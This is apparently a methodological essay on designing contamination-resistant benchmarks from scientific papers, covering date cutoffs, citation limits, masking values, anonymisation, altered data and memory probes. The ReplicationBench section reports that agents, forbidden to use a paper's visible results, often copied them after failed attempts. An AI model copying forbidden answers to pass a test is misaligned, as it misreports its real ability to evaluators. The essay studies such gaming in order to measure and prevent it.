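As new models come out with later training cutoffs, papers that were once too recent to be in the training data may no longer be. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about computer-science papers, based on exchanges between peer reviewers and authors. It uses papers from 2013–2021 for training, 2022–2023 for validation and 2024 for testing, partly to limit overlap with models' pre-training data. The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 papers.

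The split was already too old for the models Chen and colleagues tested. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-5's cutoff as 30 September 2024, so GPT-5 could have trained on any of the papers made public in the first nine months of that year. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, its four current models, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, all have a cutoff of June 2026, 18 months after the last test papers. Chen and colleagues also required accepted papers to have at least 50 citations, which favours the papers that models have memorised best.

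They reply that if memorisation explained the results, newer models would score steadily higher. On their main measure, which combines the correctness and completeness of answers, the scores were:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 68.2 | GPT-5.2: 65.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4: 58.5 | Claude 4.5: 64.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5: 60.8 | Gemini 3: 61.5 |

This is weak evidence against memorisation. Two of the three scores rose, and the fall for GPT-5.2 could have other causes, such as a change in how the model writes answers. If the earlier models had already seen the papers, a later cutoff would add little exposure, so memory could contribute to all the scores without making them rise steadily. A steady rise wouldn't have proved memorisation either, because newer models are usually more capable. A more informative test is to compare one model's scores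 on papers from before and after its cutoff, as *Test of Time* (2025) does.

The design of the task gives Chen and colleagues a better argument. The model receives the paper along with the question, so remembering the paper helps it less than it would help an agent that has to work out a hidden result. Remembering the authors' replies to reviewers could still help, because the replies are public and supply the reference answers. Chen and colleagues had the questions and answers reworded to make this less likely, but a model can recall a fact even when the wording has changed.

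### New papers with predictable findings

A new finding can rest on older facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checking articles published after models' cutoffs and found that models could judge some of the claims from memory. Some claims were about earlier events or policies, and others could be inferred by combining older facts. Similarly, a new paper may report a figure that a statistics agency had already published from the same survey.

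*BioStudyBench* shows how much of a new paper a model can predict. Li and colleagues started with 404,019 records in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, that first became public between July and September 2026. These dates are later than the stated cutoffs of all eight models they tested. They then narrowed the records down in several steps:

1. Automatic filters kept 2,131 studies that analysed existing, obtainable data and made one claim that a program could score.
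2. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tried to predict each result from the research question alone. A second automated review took these guesses into account and kept 35 studies, giving lower priority to those with findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted.
3. Scientific checks reduced the set to 33, of which 25 had data that an agent could access.

GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of 85% of the 2,131 findings. Yet when a study had found an effect, the model predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. Its numerical guesses fell inside the paper's 95% confidence interval in 52% of the cases Li and colleagues could check. When a study had found no effect, the model predicted that result only 16% of the time.

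These predictions probably come from knowledge of the field, not from leaked papers. If the training data had run past the cutoff, accuracy should have been highest for the earliest papers, but it was 85% for July, 82% for August and 83% for September. Three months is a short time in which to see a decline, but the model's bias towards predicting an effect also looks like a guess based on the published literature, where positive findings are more common.

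In the benchmark itself, an agent receives a research question and the name of a public data source, then has to find the data, analyse them and report an estimate. It passes if the estimate falls inside the paper's confidence interval or, for findings reported only as associations, if the direction and significance match. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with data and tools and three times without either:

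| Model | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 95% |
| GLM 5.3 | 27% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24% | 56% |

Across all eight models, access to data and tools raised the pass rate by an average of 47 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's 95% pass rate does not measure the share of studies it can analyse correctly, because it passed about half the tasks without any data. The gain from access is better evidence of analysis, although Li and colleagues caution that a wrong analysis can still give a result inside the interval.

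The pass rates without data are also high given that the tasks had already been screened to remove predictable findings. A screen based on one model's guesses doesn't remove everything that other models can guess. It also changes what the benchmark measures, because it favours surprising results over typical ones. With only 25 tasks, each is worth four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

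### A fixed set or a monthly one

Li and colleagues expect their set to expire once models' cutoffs pass September 2026, and propose building another with the same pipeline. A builder can instead replace the set on a regular schedule. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe ArXivMath, a set of mathematics questions that they rebuild each month from new arXiv papers. They retire each edition after three months. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a similar monthly update for questions from medical reviews.

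Creating an edition of ArXivMath takes about $100 of model calls and a day of human review. A model reads the abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers. It then writes questions from the full text of the rest and checks them before a person reviews them. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, so the model calls cost less than $2 per question. Testing models on the questions costs extra. Dekoninck and colleagues skipped the July edition because they lacked the money to create and evaluate it.

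Tasks for agents that analyse data are harder to replace. The *BioStudyBench* pipeline produced 25 tasks from three months of biomedical papers, or about eight a month, which is too few for a useful monthly score. Testing also takes a long time. Running eight models on 25 tasks with three repeats makes 600 runs with data, and at up to 90 minutes each, these could take 900 hours. For tasks like these, building a new set for each generation of models is more practical.

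A fixed set makes comparison easier while it lasts, because every model does the same tasks. After it expires, the scores of models tested in time remain valid, but a newer model's score may include recall. A refreshed set avoids this problem, but one edition can be harder than the last, and the method can change between editions. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues began choosing harder questions, gave models a computing environment and replaced their answer-checking program with a language model. In their tests on all earlier editions, the new checker graded 99.65% of responses correctly, so that change should have little effect on comparisons. However, because of the harder questions and new tools, a difference between the June and August scores may not reflect a change in the models.

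One solution is to run some of the same models on both editions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends this whenever a benchmark changes, and recommends treating the versions as separate benchmarks otherwise. Suppose an older model scores 40% on the September edition and 30% on the October one, and a new model scores 60% in October. The Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing, gives the chance of a correct answer as

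P = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for reference quality. If all questions within an edition are equally hard, the older model's scores imply that October is harder by ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 0.44. The new model's 60% corresponds to ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Adding 0.44 gives 0.85, and σ(0.85) is about 0.70, so the new model would have scored about 70% on the September edition. With around 50 questions per edition, the older model's scores could easily differ by ten points through chance, so a builder should use several models for this comparison.

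*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the Rasch model differently, linking new questions to a permanent set of known difficulty. That is riskier for a benchmark built from papers, because newer models may have seen the permanent questions and would then appear more capable than they are. An older model with fixed weights can't learn the new papers, but it has to remain available, and Anthropic guarantees access to Fable 5.1 only until September 2027. An open-weight model is a better choice because the builder can keep a copy.

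## Choosing papers by citation count

A date rule can leave a benchmark builder with very few papers. Li and colleagues ended up with 25 tasks from more than 400,000 records. A builder who needs more has to accept papers that the models may have trained on, but can choose those with few citations, which models recall less accurately. This protects less well than a date rule, because a model may still recall a rarely cited paper.

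A paper that first became public after a model's training cutoff had no citations at that point. A citation limit therefore only helps in choosing among papers released before the cutoff, at least until new models train on the later ones.

### An absolute limit or a percentile

Recall of a finding depends on how much text repeats it, not on how its paper ranks among similar papers, so it makes sense to set an absolute limit, such as at most four citations at cutoff. But Shen and colleagues note that mathematics papers receive far fewer citations on average than biomedical ones, so a single limit across fields would let in many mathematics papers and few medical ones.

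Ranking papers by citation percentile within their venue and year keeps the fields balanced but can admit well-known papers. Suppose the bottom quarter of a leading medical journal's 2019 papers have up to 40 citations, while the bottom quarter in a fisheries journal have up to 2. A bottom-quarter cutoff would accept a medical paper with 38 citations and reject a fisheries paper with 3. Ties can also let in more than a quarter of a venue's papers. If 40% have no citations, all of them are at or below the 25th percentile.

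It is safer to require both an absolute citation limit and a percentile limit. The absolute limit excludes papers that have been written about a lot, and the percentile limit excludes papers that have attracted more attention than others of their age and field.

Nobody has established what the absolute limit on citations should be. In two open training collections, Zhong and colleagues found almost no mentions of papers with four or fewer citations, so four is a cautious starting point. Larger models can recall papers with fewer citations than smaller models can, so the limit may have to fall as models grow.

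### Why age has to be held fixed

Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that a paper needs three to five years to collect enough citations for a meaningful assessment. Until then, a low count may only mean that the paper is new.

The papers that Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, turned into tasks for research agents show the problem. All five had won a distinction at a major 2025 machine-learning or language-processing conference. On 10 October 2025, their counts were:

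| Paper | Distinction | First on arXiv | Citations | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | ACL highlight | 9 June 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| Explaining time-series models | ICML spotlight | 5 June 2025 | 0 | 12 |
| Generating replay data for reinforcement learning | ICLR oral | 23 October 2024 | 8 | 21 |
| Matching images with text | ICLR spotlight | 21 October 2024 | 17 | 28 |
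| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | ICLR oral | 22 January 2025 | 24 | 64 |

The two papers from June would count as obscure under a limit of four citations, but they were only four months old and a conference had already singled them out.

A builder can control for age by comparing papers only with others from the same period. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) does this to train a model that judges which of two papers is better, using citations as the measure of quality. It pairs papers that share an arXiv subcategory and have similar publication dates, and keeps a pair only if the counts differ by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. It would keep a pair with 2 and 10 citations but drop one with 80 and 100, or one with 0 and 5. A builder looking for obscure papers should also be wary of small gaps, because a paper with one citation isn't reliably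 more obscure than one with four.

Papers that came out shortly before a model's training cutoff are the hardest to judge. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 may have been trained on the fishing paper's preprint, but other researchers had less than five months to cite it. A low citation count is therefore little evidence that the model hasn't memorised the paper, and the builder should leave such papers out.

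### Which count to use

Databases give different counts because they index different literature. Web of Science covers selected journals, books and conference proceedings, while Google Scholar also covers many preprints, theses and reports. The broader count is better for estimating exposure, since a thesis that repeats the 11.3% can enter the training data as easily as a journal article. Google Scholar has no official interface for bulk queries, but OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do, so a practical solution is to filter with one of them and then look up the remaining papers in Google Scholar by hand.

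To find a paper's citation count at the cutoff, the builder counts the citing works that were public by then. Errors in the dates can make this count too high or too low. A citing work from November 2026 may carry the placeholder date of 1 January 2026, which makes the count for a June 2026 cutoff too high. At worst, the builder then rejects a usable paper. It is more dangerous when the database lists a citing work under its journal date although its preprint came out a year earlier. The count is then too low, and the builder may accept a paper that should have failed.

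Duplicate records can also make a paper's citation count too low. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, found both an arXiv version and a published version for 13% of 997 papers, and for 45% of those on quantum computing. If a database lists the two versions as separate papers, each record shows only some of the citations, and the benchmark builder has to combine them without counting the same citing work twice.

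Today's count is easier to obtain. It can't be lower than the count at a past cutoff, apart from corrections to the database, so the same limit is stricter when applied to today's count. It may also exclude papers that people discussed widely before anyone cited them, which Shen and colleagues' results suggest models may remember. However, it also excludes some usable papers. A builder who can spare those papers should apply the limit to today's count, and otherwise to the count at cutoff. Either way, the builder has to update the count whenever they add a model with a later cutoff to the test.

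### Accuracy by citation tier

Rao and Callison-Burch used citation counts to try to separate what models remember from what they have to look up. They asked models for references in BibTeX, a format with separate fields for details such as the author, journal and page numbers. The 931 papers they used came from 40 venues in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and the citation counts came from OpenAlex.

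| Tier | How they chose the papers | Papers | Median citations, by field | Fields correct | Entries fully correct, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Most cited, 2010–2022 | 393 | 500–3,567 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Low-citation | Bottom quarter of the venue, 2015–2025 | 347 | 0–7 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent | From 2025–2026, to fall after the models' cutoffs | 191 | 0–22 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

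GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each received a paper's title and first author and could search the web. Fixed rules determined whether about 94% of the fields were correct, and a language model judged the rest. Across all tiers, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries had no errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that recency mattered most, more than the paper's field or the choice of model. Accuracy fell by 11 points from the popular tier to the low-citation tier, and by another 17 points from the low-citation tier to the recent tier. They also conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search.

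The evidence that the models rely on memory is much weaker. They searched for 97.4% of the entries, and it isn't possible to tell from the search tools whether a model copied a field from a web page or remembered it. Famous papers are also easier to find online. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% on AI papers dated 2025 to 34.6% on those dated 2026, although both years came after its October 2024 cutoff. Memory can't explain that fall, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to the time search engines take to index new papers. They also credit better search for Gemini 3 Flash getting 83.4% of fields right in the recent tier, where the other two models got 55–57%.

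GPT-5 showed a trace of memorisation in the entries it wrote without searching. It got 85.1% of the fields right in 49 such entries, 48 of which were for popular papers. But these were probably the papers it had memorised best, since it had skipped the search for them.

The study therefore doesn't isolate memory, and the 82.0% is not the share of rarely cited papers that models remember. The low-citation tier also mixes ages, because it ranks papers against others from the same venue across as many as 11 years, and the youngest are the most likely to fall in the bottom quarter. In AI, the recent papers had a median of 22 citations and the low-citation papers a median of 1, so having fewer citations can't explain the drop from the low-citation tier to the recent one.

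### What existing benchmarks require

Hardly any agent benchmark seems to set an upper citation limit or describe low citation counts as a safeguard against memorisation. The closest rule is in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), which studies which papers language models cite. It uses 120 papers on one machine-learning technique, each with 50 to 500 citations, to keep the papers comparable by excluding unusually famous or obscure ones. The minimum of 50 would not suit a builder who wants papers that models don't remember, because it excludes the least-cited papers.

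Most citation rules favour well-known work, like the 50-citation minimum for accepted papers in RPC-Bench. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) require at least 10 citations within two years for *ADRA-Bank*, which tests agents that search the literature and write reports. They filtered papers by field, date and citations in Web of Science, then had experts choose from the results, with a preference for landmark research from leading venues. The final set has 200 tasks in 10 disciplines.

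Guo and colleagues defend the limit as a deliberate trade-off. They wanted research with clear methods that other scientists had accepted, and they acknowledge that agents may perform differently on less-cited papers. The limit has a serious drawback for a builder worried about recall, because a paper that collects 10 citations in two years has attracted attention quickly, and models are more likely to have memorised it than other papers of the same age.

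*Inspire* (2026), a benchmark for literature search, looks for target papers in order of this score:

score = influential citations + total citations / 100

Influential citations are those that Semantic Scholar labels as important to the citing work. A paper with 6 influential citations and 300 citations in total scores 9, while one with no influential citations and 4 in total scores 0.04. The rarely cited papers that a benchmark builder trying to avoid memorisation wants would therefore rank last.

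Choosing well-known papers does less harm when they don't contain the answers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers, and as far as they knew, nobody had published those studies. An agent that has memorised the original paper still has to do the new study. Papers from 2024 or earlier had to be well cited in their field, but newer ones were exempt.

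ResearchGym uses dates to prevent recall and conference distinctions to ensure quality. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 highlighted papers from four 2025 conferences. They used GPT-5 to extract details such as code availability and computing needs, filtered on those details to get 90 papers, and chose five by hand. Each task withholds the paper's own method. The agent gets the paper's data and the older methods used for comparison, and has to find a better method.

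They write that their date rule ensures the models have not seen the papers. The rule was based on GPT-5's cutoff of 30 September 2024, but two of the five papers appeared on arXiv only about three weeks after that date. A two-month safety margin would have excluded both.

### What obscurity costs

Few citations may mean that few people have checked the result. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an effort to reproduce 110 papers from leading economics and political-science journals, which found coding errors in a quarter of them, excluding trivial ones such as wrong file paths. It also reports that fewer than 40% of the papers on a public reproduction platform for social science were fully reproducible by June 2024. Neither figure compares rarely cited papers with famous ones, so it remains unclear whether rarely cited papers contain more errors. But if a quarter of papers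 in leading journals have coding errors, a benchmark builder can't trust any published figure without checking it.

Even small mistakes matter when an item needs an exact answer. In one paper that Hu and colleagues describe, someone had apparently rounded 3.848456 to 3.85 and then to 3.9. A scoring rule that accepts 3.85 to 3.95 would mark the correct value wrong. In another paper, the code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other", and correcting this changed the main findings significantly.

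The remedy is to reproduce each answer before using it. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each withheld method back into its task and got close to the original scores. Rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it, so for a data-analysis item a second person should write new code from the paper's description. If the paper reports 11.3 but the correct answer turns out to be 9.6, the builder should use 9.6. An agent that enters the published figure from memory will then get the item wrong.

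Reproducing papers takes a lot of work, and one reproduction of 110 papers involved 347 social scientists. *Into the Unknown* used only papers whose first or last author could help build the benchmark. An author can also supply missing files and explain undocumented choices.

Benchmarks built from well-cited papers still need checking, because benchmark builders make mistakes too. In one of ADRA-Bank's printed examples, about a lightweight building material, the answer key marks as false the statement that the material's water absorption does not exceed 50%. But the summary of the same paper gives 19.4% for the version it highlights.

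A builder should require a paper's data but treat the authors' code as optional, because they can write new code to reproduce an answer but usually can't replace missing data. Requiring the code too would also narrow what the benchmark measures. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, points out that a benchmark built only from papers with working code provides no evidence about papers without it.

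A low limit on citations reduces variety because it favours fields that cite little and topics that interest few people. Quotas can correct for this. Rao and Callison-Burch spread their selection across venues, with a minimum for each, and Guo and colleagues took equal numbers of papers from each discipline.

A low citation limit also picks up records that aren't research papers, such as correction notices, because these are rarely cited. Rao and Callison-Burch removed 66 records from their sample, including corrections, news items, whole conference volumes and entries with unreliable details. Judging by their tier sizes before and after the removal, 50 of these were among the 397 low-citation records (about 13%), compared with 7 among the 400 popular ones.

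An agent's score on rarely cited papers may overstate or understate its true ability on well-known ones. Well-known papers may have cleaner data and more standard methods, or they may be well known because the analysis was unusually difficult. The benchmark's builder should therefore state which kind of paper the score covers.

### Visibility that citations miss

A paper can be well known to people who don't write papers, so its result can appear in training data many times without raising its citation count. Shen and colleagues report that earlier studies found only moderate correlations between citations and attention from sources such as news and social media.

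Popular code is one sign that a paper is well known. *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark in which agents set up and run code from research projects, lists the GitHub stars of its 45 source repositories. The median is 14, but the mean is 224 because a few repositories are much more popular, including two with 1,069 and 1,618 stars. A benchmark with a low median can still contain famous projects, so the builder has to check every paper.

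Papers whose answers someone has already checked in public are also more exposed than their citation counts suggest. Hu and colleagues found two of the papers in their benchmark through posts on X about problems in reproducing them, and these posts had 61,500 and 18,700 views. Formal reproduction reports add to the exposure because they repeat a paper's main figures.

A textbook or survey article may add only one citation, or none if the database doesn't index it, but it often restates a result and reaches many readers. If the limit is four citations, the builder can read every citing work, and should exclude the paper if one of them is a widely used handbook that gives the 11.3% in a table. The builder should also search the web for the title, the repository and the result itself (for example, "cold storage", "fishing" and "11.3%") to find press coverage and policy documents. No study has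 established how many stars or news stories are too many, so the builder should set a limit in advance and publish it with the benchmark.

### An example with 1,000 papers

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder has 1,000 economics papers and wants to test models whose latest cutoff is 30 June 2026, with a two-month safety margin. The builder applies the quick filters first, because reproducing an answer can take days.

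1. **Date.** Seventy papers first became public after the end of August 2026, and 520 did so by 30 June 2023, at least three years before the cutoff. The builder drops the 410 in between, including the fishing paper, because the models may have seen them and their citation counts are not yet informative.
2. **Citations.** Of the 520 older papers, 120 had at most four citations at the cutoff and were in the bottom quarter for their venue and year. The 70 new papers skip this step.
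3. **Data.** The builder can download the data for 40 of the older papers and 20 of the new ones.
4. **Visibility.** A search finds press coverage, a popular repository or a textbook summary for five older papers and two new ones.
5. **Quality.** The builder can reproduce the main result, or correct it with confidence, for 14 older papers and 7 new ones.

| Papers left after each filter | Older papers | New papers | Total |
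|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 520 | 70 | 590 |
| Citations | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Data | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Visibility | 35 | 18 | 53 |
| Quality | 14 | 7 | 21 |

The builder labels the two groups separately because a model could still have memorised the 14 older papers. Asking each model for the published result, as *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* does, may remove a few more papers. At this rate, a benchmark of 50 papers would need about 2,400 candidates even before that test.

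## Writing tasks that recall alone does not solve

Choosing papers carefully makes it less likely that a model remembers the answers, but some risk remains. In the example with 1,000 papers, 14 of the final 21 were old enough for the models to have trained on them. A builder can also write each item so that remembering the result helps little or not at all. There are five ways to do this, and each can be applied to the fishing item, which supplies the survey data but not the paper.

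### Hiding the published values

Some benchmarks give agents the paper because the task is to follow its methods. The builder then has to remove the result from the text, which FIRE-Bench avoids by having agents rediscover a finding without the paper. In the fishing paper, the builder would replace 11.3% with a marker wherever it appears, along with any numbers that reveal it. If a table still shows average weekly incomes of $50.00 without the subsidy and $55.65 with it, the agent can work out the 11.3% by division.

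Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, hid values in 20 astrophysics papers and tested how much hiding them mattered. They found candidate papers through a call to several research communities and by approaching authors directly. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed, report several numerical results and have its complete data available. Its main computations had to run in under six hours on a workstation with four processor cores and one GPU. Each paper's authors supplied their code, and at least one of them had to work closely with the benchmark's builders. The builders did not select papers by date or citation count. The papers date from 2018 to 2025, so models could have trained on many of them.

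The 111 tasks come from the 20 papers, and in most cases one of the paper's authors wrote the task. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a table from the Gaia space telescope that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest, which could take an expert several weeks, is to build a method for simulating gravity and report its typical error. An agent gets credit only if every number in its answer is within a tolerance set by the paper's authors.

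To hide the answers, Ye and colleagues split each manuscript into paragraph-sized pieces. They gave a language model the tasks and their answers, and it copied out each piece with markers in place of the answers. A model then searched the masked text for values that the first pass had missed. This cost less than $5 per paper. They also removed all figures.

They ran two more tests. In one, agents received the manuscript with the values visible. In the other, called the no-execution baseline here, agents could not run code but had to submit a best guess for every task. The baseline figures are averages over 10 samples per paper.

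| Model | Score, values hidden | Score, values visible | Correct guesses without code | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3% | 46% | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.3% | 16% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| o3 | 13.6% | 24% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 22% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 23% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

Ye and colleagues report that leaving values visible raised some agents' scores by 15–20% or more. In the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 27 percentage points and o4-mini gained 15. The instructions forbade agents to use the paper's results and warned that these might be wrong, but agents often copied them after several failed attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing. Neither did Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score with values hidden (22%) and scored 19% with them visible. The scores with visible values come from a single run, so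 differences of a few points mean little.

An agent that copies a forbidden number from the page might also enter one from memory, and hiding values can't prevent that. The no-execution baseline partly checks for this. No model guessed more than 8.3% of the answers, but Ye and colleagues caution that this is not a strict upper limit on contamination, because the test measures memorisation only within the replication task. A model that fails to produce a value there may still produce it when prompted differently. An agent that can't run code also has no results of its own to choose between, so the baseline misses memories that are only strong enough to guide that choice.

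The baseline can also overstate memorisation, since a model can infer some answers from the rest of the manuscript or from general knowledge. It is still a useful comparison for the main score. With reasoning, o4-mini did as well without running code as in the full test, so its full-test score provides no evidence that it can do the analyses. This doesn't prove that it guessed in the full test, where it attempted only 58% of the tasks and was told not to guess.

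Requiring exact answers keeps the no-data baseline low. BioStudyBench accepts a wider range of answers, and GPT-6 Astra passed about half of the benchmark's tasks without data. The models in the table are also much older than GPT-6 Astra and may have memorised less, so benchmark builders should rerun the baseline for every new model.

### Removing titles, authors and method names

A model can recognise a paper even when the task hides its result. The gravity task in *ReplicationBench* requires the agent to use the method "as described in the Abacus paper", which names both the method and its source. To anonymise the fishing item, the builder would remove the title, author names and name of the subsidy programme, and replace the village names in the data with codes. The instruction might then refer to "an equipment subsidy for coastal households". *FrontierOR* similarly rewrites the descriptions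 of its optimisation problems.

This removes the title and first author, which models tend to remember best about a paper, and makes the paper harder to find by searching the web. However, the remaining context can be a stronger cue than a name, as it was for the biographies in the *Hubble* experiments. Mentioning a subsidy, coastal households and weekly income may be enough for a model to recall 11.3, even if it can't identify the study.

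Models can also recognise a paper after names are removed. Gloire and Mitra's model could often identify the author from a title and abstract, and in Singh's experiment renaming removed only part of the advantage from exposure.

Anonymising too much can damage the task. An analyst who doesn't know the country or the survey months can't adjust properly for the monsoon. The builder should keep whatever the analysis needs and accept that some models may recognise the study.

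### Asking for a detail from the body of the paper

Abstracts, news stories and citing works repeat a paper's main result but seldom its secondary ones. The builder could ask for the effect in villages without mains electricity instead of the overall effect. The fishing paper reports this figure, 4.7%, only in an appendix. A model that knows the paper only through other texts is unlikely to have seen it, but one trained on the full paper may still recall it.

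In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used LitQA2, an early benchmark of this kind, to test agents that search the biology literature. It has 248 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer that had to be in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The question writers looked for obscure intermediate findings in papers from the previous 36 months, and were told to require some reasoning. They often searched Google Scholar to check that the answer wasn't easy to find, and periodically tried drafts on ChatGPT. Skarlinski and colleagues dropped questions that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

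The agent PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly, about the same as human experts (67.7%), who had web access and roughly a week to work. All but one of the search-based systems tested did better than models without search. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also found that scores rose sharply when models could search the source papers. These gaps suggest the models did not remember many of the answers.

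LitQA2 now offers less protection against memorisation because its source papers all predate the training cutoffs of current models. *Aviary* (2024) reports that 199 of the questions are public and 49 were held out, and it used 149 of the public ones to train agents. The multiple-choice format is another weakness, because a model can sometimes recognise an answer it couldn't produce unprompted.

LitQA3, the successor to LitQA2, requires agents to write the answer themselves. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 168 questions, most of them new and the rest taken from LitQA2 and reworded where necessary. Rewording a question doesn't change its answer, so a model trained on the LitQA2 version could still benefit. Builders who reuse questions should report scores on the reused and new ones separately.

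GPT-5.2 Pro has the best score on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, at 85.1%. The company last updated the leaderboard in March 2026, according to its *Edison Advances*, so the latest models are missing. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reported 79.9% for GPT-5.2 with tools, close to the 81.5% in the original report. That run covered all 168 questions in the public dataset, so none seem to have been held back. High scores will become harder to interpret as newer models train on text that includes these questions.

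In LitQA2-FullText-Search, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) scores agents on how well they rank the papers likely to contain the answer, rather than on the answer itself. Remembering the answer doesn't directly help, but a model that recognises the source paper can search for it by name.

### Changing a parameter

A builder can also alter the task so that the published number is wrong. Suppose the fishing paper's 11.3% means that average income is 11.3% higher with the subsidy than without it. If the builder raises every income in the subsidised group by 5%, the ratio of the two averages becomes 1.113 × 1.05, or about 1.169, and the correct answer becomes 16.9%. An agent that enters 11.3 fails, and the builder has good evidence that the number came from memory or a lookup.

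The change has to be large enough to separate the new answers from the old ones. The three defensible analyses originally gave 8.9, 11.3 and 12.6. After a 5% increase they give 14.3, 16.9 and 18.2, so the lowest new answer is above the highest old one. A 1% increase would move 11.3 only to 12.4, which is too close to the original 12.6. The instruction shouldn't mention the change, because an agent told about it could start from 11.3 and do the multiplication.

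A benchmark builder can keep the data genuine by changing the instruction instead. For example, the builder could tell agents to leave out the monsoon months, after rerunning the analysis that way to find the new answer. The builder also has to check that the paper doesn't already report that version as a robustness test.

The best evidence for this technique comes from experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models had memorised competition problems but solved almost none once the numbers changed. Templates make such changes easy to make. For SeqQA2, a set of DNA and protein tasks in *LABBench2*, Laurent and colleagues wrote 20 question templates and made 20 versions of each with different sequences or data.

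An alteration can also make memory more useful. For ProtocolQA2, another part of *LABBench2*, experts introduced an error into a laboratory protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and asked which mistake would explain a failed experiment. A model that remembers the published protocol can find the error by comparing the two versions. The unpublished protocols in the set avoid this problem. To block recall, the correct answer has to be a consequence of the change, as 16.9% is, rather than the change itself.

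An agent given altered data can still remember how the economists did the analysis and repeat it. Memory could also lower its score if it correctly gets 16.9 from the altered data, remembers the published 11.3 and decides that its analysis must be wrong. After the test, the builder should label the altered file clearly so that nobody mistakes it for the real survey.

### Scoring working code

The agent can submit a program that reads a survey file and returns the estimated effect, instead of submitting a number. The builder then runs the program on several files the agent hasn't seen, such as one with the subsidised incomes raised by 5% and one with no effect. A program that always prints 11.3 will fail on both.

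Some SeqQA2 tasks have many correct answers. They ask for primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine which stretch a laboratory reaction copies. Because many designs are valid, Laurent and colleagues check an answer by simulating the reaction with the submitted primers. Remembering a published design might help an agent, but its answer doesn't have to match that design to be marked correct.

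An agent can still reproduce code its model memorised from the paper's repository, and that code will work on new files. Supplying the repository removes the advantage of remembering it, but may make the task too easy. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results when given its code. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now describes the benchmark as solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a new set of tools.

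Longer tasks can be expensive to run. In BixBench3, a set of 20 computational biology tasks based on papers, Edison Scientific had agents produce 138 outputs. Average scores for the 13 models ranged from 0.00 to 0.48, and an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. At that price, one attempt by each model at every task would cost about $11,000.

Papers also leave out much of what an agent needs to write the code. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined 8,921 requirements from PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers. The median paper fully specified only 45.3% of its requirements. The most common gap was missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model. If a builder scores code against such details without supplying them, a model that remembers the original repository has an unfair advantage. The instruction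 for the fishing item should therefore state which incomes count as extreme and how to adjust for the season. If making those choices is part of the test, the builder should instead accept the result of any defensible choice.

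## Testing what a model remembers of the chosen papers

After choosing the papers and writing the items, a benchmark builder can give each model *memory probes*, which are questions asked outside the benchmark to find out what the model remembers of a target paper. Probes take little effort to run, and they can catch well-remembered papers that passed a date or citation rule. They can also miss a paper the model remembers or flag one it doesn't, and different kinds of probe detect different kinds of memory.

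| Probe | What the model gets | What it has to produce | How the builder scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Cold storage and household income in fishing villages" | The method and findings | A judge compares the answer with the paper |
| Recitation | The title and authors | A passage or the reference list | Word overlap with the original |
| Recognition | The anonymised instruction and survey data | Title, authors, journal and year | Match with the true details |
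| Completion | The abstract up to "raised weekly household income by" | The rest of the sentence | Match with the original |

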